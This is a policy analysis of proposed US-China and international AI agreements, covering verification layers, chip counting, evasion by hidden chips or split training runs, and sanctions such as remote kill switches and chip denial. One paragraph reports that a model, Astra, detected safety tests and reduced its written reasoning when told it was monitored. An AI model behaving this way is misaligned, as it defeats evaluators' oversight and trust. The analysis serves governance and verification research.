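After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Without rules on these points, a government that stayed silent about an accident could deny breaking any promise.

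Bessent gave more details of the plan in a November speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Such exchanges could help both countries without either losing a competitive advantage, so they are a plausible place to begin, but they would provide little evidence of how either country would respond to a limit.

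Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Even Bessent's account left the agreement's scope unclear. He first referred to "any military decisions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and later to launching a "major military operation". If a person had ordered the operation, a drone that chose its own targets might violate the broader version but not the narrower one. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control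 AI In Military Situations* (2026).

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two countries had done better in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Although that statement was not legally binding either, and inspectors could not easily verify compliance, both governments included the same promise in their published summaries, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*.

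### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed it when it opened for signature that September, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. It needed five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, but had none a year after it opened for signature.

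The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each member can either apply the treaty's duties or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks, and it must declare which it has chosen. A government could therefore ratify the treaty and still rely largely on voluntary measures for frontier developers, as long as it could argue that these dealt with the risks.

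The treaty does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Hugging Face attack began during testing, so a government and its critics could disagree about whether the treaty would have covered OpenAI's experiment.

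Members must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. Each must also have a domestic body that oversees compliance. The treaty provides for no international inspectors or fines, and members are to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. It has the same main weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention, which is that a government could hide a breach by leaving it out of its report.

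The United States signed the convention, a binding AI treaty with broad exemptions, under President Biden. It is too early to tell from the convention whether states would obey such a treaty, and American ratification looks unlikely while President Trump opposes global governance of AI.

### The EU's power to fine and inspect

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so compliance is in effect a condition of market access. Its duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. If training a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model could pose risks to the whole EU market, and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

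Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or have independent experts do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53.

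Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI accepted only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, whereas a company that declined to join the Seoul commitments had no obligations under them. But the Act excludes military and national security uses, and most research on a model before its release. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

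By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and it may need much longer to conclude a case. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, it opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine on the company two years later. A similar delay in an AI case could outlast several generations of models, although the Commission can ask for information or restrict a model before imposing a fine.

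### What these promises predict about a treaty

Companies and governments have mostly kept promises that required little of them or served their own interests, such as describing a model's abilities or holding another meeting. They have been less reliable about keeping promises that would have opened them to outside scrutiny or slowed their work. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that countries often comply with treaties because the treaties require little change.

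But companies would probably do more under binding rules than this record suggests. A charter could protect a careful company from careless competitors, which voluntary promises rarely do. Companies also respond differently when a government has legal power over them. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 ban on foreign access to its newest models despite disagreeing with it, and according to Fortune, the US government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned. However, one company obeying its own government is no evidence that the United States would use the same power to keep a promise to China.

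In other respects the record may be too encouraging. The companies volunteered, often helped write the promises and could leave out whatever they disliked. A charter would have to bind companies and governments that had refused even these weaker promises, and would probably require more of everyone it covered.

There is also no good comparison group, because nobody knows how much testing OpenAI or Google would have done without the White House commitments, or whether governments would have founded their AI institutes without the Bletchley summit. Three years is a short time to judge promises about such a fast-changing technology, and the EU has had enforcement powers for only a small part of it. The first EU case against a large American developer would be a better test than any of the declarations, particularly if the US government objected and the Commission had to decide whether to continue.

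## Whether breaches of an AI agreement could be detected

Members of a charter could respond to a breach only if they found out about it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, says that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

Most of the evidence on checks for breaches comes from design studies, in which researchers work out how a device or an inspection might function and what could defeat it. Researchers can show this way that a check is possible in principle, but they need skilled opponents to test it before they can tell whether it would withstand a government determined to cheat.

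### What outsiders can observe

TSMC of Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a small number of factories and record who bought them. Chips already in use are harder to trace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. They would count the chips in each building and install cameras to check that none were removed.

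Servers in known places could also help to prove where a chip is by each sending it a message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Such software could help to catch smugglers, but knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for.

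Satellites can photograph large data centres, and electricity companies know how much power the centres use, but neither the images nor the power records show what the chips are computing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

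Staff are another source of information. A frontier project needs engineers, technicians and security guards, and some of them will know what the chips are for.

Inspectors could also test finished models, but the results are reliable only if the model behaves normally during the test. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that safety researchers were testing it. When the researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. A charter that relied only on testing finished models would have the same weakness, so inspectors would also need evidence about how developers trained the models.

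Neither the American nor the Chinese government yet has all the information it would need about its own companies. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

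Chinese regulators have wider powers, but several agencies share them, and China has no specialised central body for AI safety. The technology analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a service to the public. The rules do not give an independent evaluator ongoing access while a company trains a model.

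### How many chips a forbidden training run needs

Suppose a charter banned training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP. An advanced chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but a training run might use only 40 per cent of that capacity, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes:

10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

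The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A single site of that size would be difficult to hide.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If their algorithms improve threefold a year, the requirements for a model of the same ability shrink quickly:

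| Time after the charter begins | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 13.5 MW |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |

If the ceiling stayed at 10^26 FLOP, then after two years a developer could use a ninth of the permitted compute to train the model that negotiators had wanted to prevent. This would not breach the agreement, so inspectors would have no breach to detect. Members could lower the ceiling every year, but they would then have to monitor many more data centres, including some that universities and ordinary businesses use.

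Nobody knows how fast the ceiling would have to fall. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which is a little less than a threefold reduction each year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months. After two years, the run in the example would need roughly 1,000 chips if the halving time were 5 months and 8,800 if it were 14. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that small models had benefited much less than large ones from such efficiency gains, so a single rate may not suit every kind of run.

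Inspections could also come too late, since a 100-day training run could begin and end between two visits six months apart. After two years of threefold annual improvement, a developer that still had all 29,000 chips could train the same model in about 11 days. In the repeated game, a state that would gain a lasting lead had to be caught before it finished. Occasional visits could not ensure that, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring, or records they could check soon after a run began.

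### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods, or "layers", for checking how governments and companies use thousands of chips over several months. The study is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed when it was published.

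Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer had trained its declared models as it claimed and that the models had passed the required tests. They would also have to rule out undeclared work, whether in known data centres or on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer of verification could do all of this if governments fully developed it, and that using several would compensate for failures in any of them.

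The first layer uses security features inside the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing seals off a program and its data, even from the machine's owner, and can produce a signed record of what ran. Chips with suitable features could log their own activity for later analysis, which would give this layer the smallest margin of error. Some of these features are already common, but each government would have to trust chips that a rival's companies had designed or made. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip sold to Chinese customers, which Nvidia denied. Engineers still need a reliable way to compare a finished chip with its published design. Governments might also have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

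The second layer is network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so this traffic should match the work the developer has declared. Technicians could add some taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips. Inspectors would also need software to show that the chips had done only the declared work. The analysis would run on small groups of computers that governments would have to build and that both sides could physically guard.

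The third layer relies on analog sensors, such as power meters. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on a trusted computer and check that they got the same results. The sensors would then help them judge whether the declared work accounted for all the computing the chips could have done. The method requires good estimates of the power and computing each task should take. It also requires repeatable calculations, which are hard to achieve because the same program can give slightly different results each time it runs. Removing all variation from one model's answers is much easier than removing it from a whole data centre, where any software update could bring it back.

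The other three layers depend on people. The fourth layer, whistleblower programmes, would let employees report violations confidentially to a designated body. These programmes need legal protection for whistleblowers and a safe way for them to make contact, but no new technology, so states could set them up soon. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever is responsible. Despite its size, the Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 16 years before its first important defector came forward.

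In the fifth layer, inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. States could begin these interviews with little preparation too, although it is unclear how well employees could lie if they were trained or frightened. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could also abuse them.

The sixth layer, national intelligence, covers spies, intercepted communications and access to a rival's computers. A state can use it without the other side's consent, and the large powers already do. But other governments may be unable to check a spy agency's claims, as happened when the United States accused Russia of breaking the missile treaty.

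Satellite images and published information could supplement all six layers. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

The layers may also share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could both fail if a government kept its project to a small, loyal group. Taps and sensors would probably both rely on the same kind of trusted computers to analyse their data. Suppose three methods each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent if their failures are unrelated, but only 50 per cent if they always fail together.

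### Checking a model without copying it

An inspector who can see what a computer is doing might also learn its owner's secrets. Cryptography might prevent this. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. A developer might use this method to prove that a training run stayed below a set limit. The strongest methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, are still too slow for routine use on the largest models.

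*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that its author published to invite criticism, describes a system that would not depend on such proofs. It uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Even a small change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the hash. The system would work in four steps:

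1. Taps in the data centre record traffic between machines, and the operator stores the records on site.
2. The taps send inspectors only the hashes of those records.
3. Inspectors later pick some records at random, and the operator puts them into a sealed computer at the data centre. A matching hash shows that the operator has not altered them.
4. The sealed computer reports only what the two governments agreed to disclose, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

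Random checks can be effective even if they cover very little of the traffic. If inspectors examine one record in a thousand, the chance that they pick at least one of the 5,000 records left by a forbidden project is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 per cent. If the project leaves only 100 records, the chance is about 10 per cent. Both figures assume that the sealed computer would correctly identify any forbidden record it checked.

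Neither government would have to trust the other's chips, because each could supply its own simple devices and inspectors would compare the results. But both would have to accept a lot of physical surveillance. Cameras and guards would watch who entered the data centre and which machines they touched, and sensors would monitor for hidden radio or sound signals. The draft suggests putting people of different backgrounds in each inspection team so that members could watch one another.

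The protection needed depends on how sensitive the calculations are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says confidential computing can already handle less sensitive calculations on a limited scale. The most sensitive ones would require serious investment in data-centre security.

Verification could also hinder innovation and give whoever controls it a great deal of information about other people's work. To reduce these risks, Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing. If a verification device could also shut chips down, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

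### What American and Chinese researchers accept

Some researchers from both countries agree that verification is worth pursuing. In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches that could complement one another: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Baker and colleagues' layers roughly fit this division. Whistleblowing and interviews are forms of oversight, hashes and repeated calculations can supply proof, and secure chips and network taps are part of the infrastructure.

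Shih and colleagues accept that verification could give each country more confidence that the other was keeping its promises, and think this could widen cooperation on cross-border dangers. They also accept that some methods are much less mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. They think researchers should develop the methods in a way both countries can trust.

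American and Soviet scientists set a precedent for that approach in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of monitoring a limit on such tests. A similar exercise for AI could use a model with no commercial or military value, so that neither country would risk losing anything important.

Interest in technical proof extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that AI systems should keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Developers could then use cryptography to prove facts to outsiders without revealing the model or its data. However, scholars cannot commit their governments. The exchanges on testing and incidents that Washington described after the 2026 summits would not require either country to open its data centres.

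### What exists in late 2026

Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines network taps with DiFR, a method that checks a model's output by recalculating it and allows for slight differences between runs. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 chips where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

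These descriptions come from the builders and cover work in progress rather than results. A successful test on one rack would still be far from showing that the technology works in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips run by a hostile government.

Few people work on verifying AI agreements. The Future of Life Institute initiated what Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the first treaty-verification workshop of its kind, and about 40 people attended. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

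Estimates of how soon the methods could be ready depend heavily on political support. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford group, finds that many agreements could be verifiable without speculative technological advances, although some would need major investment. The table compares its estimate for data centres with others.

| Method | What exists | Estimated time to use |
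|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Ordinary equipment | Immediate, with access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Relatively little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Designs | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) |
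| Verification of rules for AI in data centres | Partial pilots | A few years with serious effort (*Verification for International AI Governance*) |

These are judgments by people who work on the technology, and none of these people gives a date by which a government could rely on it. Scher and Thiergart also say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research first.

Cost estimates are even less certain. The working draft on retrofitting data centres sets a target of keeping the added equipment below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent. These are targets rather than measured costs, and they exclude the cost of developing the technology. If the 29,000 chips in the earlier example cost $40,000 each, or about $1.2 billion in total, the limits would be about $120 million and $12 million. Even the lower figure is close to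 the annual budget of the main American testing centre, but a developer that could afford the chips could probably afford it.

Governments that wanted a binding limit today would have to use cruder methods. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, thinks a pause in training would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, so the state of the technology affects how much legitimate work an agreement would stop as well as the chance of detecting a breach.

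### Hidden chips, copied models and false alarms

Monitoring declared data centres would not reveal chips that a government had not declared. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Its median estimate of 140,000 is almost five times the number in the example. The range is wide because nobody has a full record of where chips go after their first sale. A charter would therefore need to count existing chips as well as new ones, and the starting number would remain somewhat uncertain.

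Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could work together on a large run, so exempting small data centres would be risky. Six such groups would have enough chips for the original example. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a small group of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could have fast internal connections and an external one that is fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the group to share in a large training run. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing a company's code, but they would need regular access to the equipment.

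Small accounting errors matter more as algorithms improve, because the forbidden run then needs less computing. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and its operator can account for 97 per cent of their working time, the missing 3 per cent equals the work of 3,000 chips. At the start of the charter, that would be about a tenth of what the forbidden run required. Two years later, the same 3 per cent would be almost enough for the whole run.

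Limits on training do not control a model that already exists. Anyone with a copy of its files can run it on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it, and governments cannot recall models that developers have released openly. Security measures could help keep a new model's files inside a monitored data centre, where inspectors could check how people used it. These checks would also matter if developers got more of a model's abilities from further training after the main run, or from giving it more computing time for each problem.

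Inspectors would also have to deal with innocent errors, because a mismatch in the records could mean cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the analysis software. A system that made a million checks a day and wrongly flagged one in a million would average one false alarm a day. Treating every alarm as a breach would soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring them would let a cheat pass off breaches as errors. Governments would have to test the system to learn what errors were normal, then agree on how to investigate other mismatches and how much more an operator would have to disclose at each stage.

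Even perfect verification would establish only whether states had followed the rule they agreed on. Baker and colleagues note that a training run can stay below a ceiling and still produce an unsafe model. The working draft goes further, arguing that inspectors learn too little from total compute. It proposes collecting evidence on each use of a model so that inspectors could check for unapproved models and forbidden purposes. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies more on tracking chips and restricting the scale of training. Inspectors would need to know less about what developers do with permitted models, but improvements in algorithms could weaken this approach more.

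Some of a charter's other duties would need different checks. An outside evaluator could confirm that a developer had tested a model before release, provided that the released version was the one the evaluator saw. A hidden safety incident might leave no unusual pattern in a data centre's power use or chip records, so other governments would depend much more on victims, employees and their own spies to enforce a duty to report incidents.

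## Who would punish a breach, and with what

Suppose the leading AI company in the United States or China begins a 100-day training run that a charter forbids. Another member finds strong evidence of the run, but the company's government refuses to admit inspectors. Published designs for AI agreements differ in who would respond, what the responders would lose by acting, and whether the response could hurt a country with nuclear weapons, a Security Council veto and a large stock of AI chips.

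### A council of two

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California sets some of the strictest limits. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the ceiling in the earlier example. About 290 advanced chips could reach that limit in 100 days, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as much compute. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

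A technical body would coordinate inspections under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Council could then order a challenge inspection, and the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on data centres.

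All these Council decisions require consensus, so the accused government could veto the inspection, the finding and the sanctions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it.

The draft treaty offers one way around the veto. Any member with credible evidence could take a Protective Action without the Council's approval. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Other members would promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or retaliate for it. The United States and China could probably make this work against a small state, but using it against each other would require a nuclear-armed government to tolerate an attack on its own data centres because of a promise it had made years earlier.

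The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most international lawyers do not extend that right to a danger that may be months or years away. The UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to accept such an agreement. They expect this to change if leaders come to see superintelligence as a threat to everyone, including whoever builds it. Leaders who believed this would have little reason to cheat, and the two powers could concentrate on stopping third countries. The draft agreement is much weaker if either power's leaders stop believing it.

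In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a similar training limit signed by China and the NATO countries. He argues that if members could not switch off one another's chips, "only minor material factors" would bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation would be worth most if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with countries without it, which Finke considers uncertain.

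A government could also leave the treaty rather than break it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. A state leaving to use those chips would have little reason to follow the procedure. Finke recommends four months' notice, because a non-member that obtained enough chips might build a competing data centre that quickly. Shorter notice would make the treaty safer to join, but would give the remaining members less time to respond.

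### Switches in a rival's data centres

Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that could permanently disable the chips in each other's data centres. Chips could be designed to need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the two countries could put important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

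Among these designs, a remote switch is the only peaceful sanction that could stop a great power's training run within days. But each government would have to trust a rival not to use it in a trade dispute or at the start of a war. Switching off the chips would also harm any hospitals and banks that used the same data centres. A government planning to cheat would try to use chips without switches, so the sanction works only if inspectors have already found nearly all of them.

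Forethought, a research organisation, describes an arrangement in which American allies would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to its best models, and could destroy American data centres if it later withdrew that access. Forethought sees this as a late step, for when the world has understood the strategic importance of advanced AI.

### A framework first, penalties later

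In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue that the most workable AI treaty may be a framework convention that leaves the details to later protocols. But they warn that it could be as ineffective as many earlier framework conventions unless it also imposed strong duties from the start on matters where states already agree.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 discussion paper from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, describes a possible safety protocol with four tiers:

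- Low-risk systems would need no international rules.
- Developers of higher-risk systems would need a licence based on common standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems.
- Nobody could build systems that posed an extreme risk until there were sufficient safeguards.

A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but it would eventually have to apply everywhere. The paper recommends adopting the convention and its first protocols as soon as possible and improving them over time, because AI is developing quickly and nobody knows when the most dangerous systems will arrive. The convention would also cover access to AI and a share of its economic benefits, which would give states without AI companies a reason to join. The paper argues that governments are more likely to agree to share these benefits, and to keep their promises, if they commit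 before the benefits exist.

Members could later punish a violator by withdrawing the same benefits, either its place in the joint laboratory or its portion of the shared income. The loss could matter a great deal to a country with no frontier developer of its own, but much less to the United States or China.

States may also agree on detailed duties too late or not at all. They adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after the 1985 ozone convention. The tobacco convention's first protocol, on smuggling, came nine years after the convention and took another six to enter into force. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, which is far from certain, then after nine years the work that needed 29,000 chips in the earlier example would need only one or two.

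A treaty's penalty can also be easy for governments to avoid. Under the Kyoto Protocol's compliance rules, a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 10 million tonnes would have 13 million deducted from its allowance for the next period. But countries negotiated their own allowances for that period, and Canada left the protocol before it could be penalized for missing its target.

If only a framework convention were in force, the company in the example would not have broken any international limit. If a safety protocol were also in force, other members could take the dispute to the adjudication body the Canadian paper proposes, but they would still need a way to make the company's government obey the ruling.

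### Exclusion from markets

Trager and 11 co-authors (2023) propose that an International AI Organization certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country's rules for civilian AI met common standards and whether its government enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. According to GovAI's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, the standards could require these import bans, and perhaps also bans on exporting AI inputs such as specialised chips. A country that kept trading with a violator could then lose its own certification. A few large countries could start the system without waiting for the rest.

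Aviation offers a partial precedent. The American aviation regulator rates how well other governments oversee their airlines. From 2021 to 2023 it gave Mexico a failing grade, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until their government improved its oversight. But Mexico needed the American market, and no other country could have put as much pressure on the United States.

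The import ban would reach beyond AI companies. If a Chinese developer sold nothing abroad, other countries could still refuse Chinese cars designed with its models. But customs officers could not tell from a car which model had helped design it. Members of the Montreal Protocol faced this problem with products made using ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer containing them, and in 1993 they decided a ban on such products was not feasible. A ban on all Chinese goods would be simpler to enforce but cost importing countries far more.

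A narrower proposal would apply only to AI products. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argued that middle powers should pool their markets and admit only developers that accept pre-release testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They suggest that the EU's members, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa could take part. Together these countries account for more than a quarter of the world's economic output. The EU can already withdraw a model from its market, so it would not need a new sanction.

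Whether a company would leave such a market depends on what the rule required. A company that earned $6 billion a year in profit from the pooled market would stay if the rule required tests and audits costing $500 million. But it would leave if it had to give up a training run that it expected to add $10 billion a year to its profits elsewhere.

Past disputes fit this reasoning fairly well. Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI made enough changes to restore the service within about a month. That May, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. Meta has been more willing to withdraw products. It blocked news on its platforms in Canada in 2023 rather than pay publishers, and in 2024 it withheld a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. No government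 in these cases asked a company to give up its most capable model worldwide.

Retaliation by the company's home government may be a greater threat than the company's departure. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax that would have fallen mainly on American technology companies, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that had digital taxes or regulations. The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *Capability club* says the United States also used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

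Middle powers are vulnerable because they depend on the products they would exclude. ECFR estimates that the United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and counts 73 advanced models from those two countries in 2024 and 13 from everyone else. If the pool excluded a leading American developer, businesses in the pool would lose access to that developer's models. They could still download open models, including ones from companies that ignored the charter.

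Pooling markets would help if members shared the cost of retaliation. They could agree to respond together to a tariff on any member, or delay penalties until enough countries had joined. But the potential members do not yet agree on how far to go. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain did not sign the September Call, although it has promised to lead work on a global agreement. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes the more modest aim of preserving these countries' ability to choose between American and Chinese technology. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges safety advocates to turn from global governance to middle powers' national interests.

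BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser who thought "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause. The adviser wanted middle powers to form a coalition to gain the leverage Canada lacked. In the example, such a coalition could ban the company's products and make the run less profitable, but it probably could not stop a government that wanted the model for its armed forces.

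### Denial of chips

A charter's members could instead refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them. TSMC dominates chip production, ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced machines, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues propose that members deny chips to non-members by default. They would also require the Council's consent for sales of chip-making equipment between members, because a country could otherwise join, build up its industry and then leave.

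The United States has tried denial on a large scale. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it later persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their rules on equipment. The controls had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained competitive models anyway, and smugglers brought many chips into China.

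American policy has also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government began requiring Nvidia to have a licence to sell the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, and Nvidia recorded a loss of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and orders. In August the government agreed to license the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips.

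To use chips as a sanction under a treaty, members would have to promise a reliable supply to countries that complied and withhold it from countries that did not, even when their own companies wanted the sales. Denying chips for years or licensing them for a fee does not work this way. The United States imposed its controls to slow China's military and technological progress, not because China had broken a safety rule. If China expects to lose access to chips whatever it does, the threat of losing them gives it no reason to comply with a charter. If it expects the United States to sell the chips for a share of the revenue, it has little reason to fear the threat.

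A great power can also retaliate by restricting its own exports. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of companies already subject to them.

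China's own chip production further weakens denial as a punishment. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each did only half the work of the chip in the earlier example, 200,000 of them could complete three training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. Denial may therefore limit, for several years, how many models China can train and run, but it is a poor way to prevent a single large training run.

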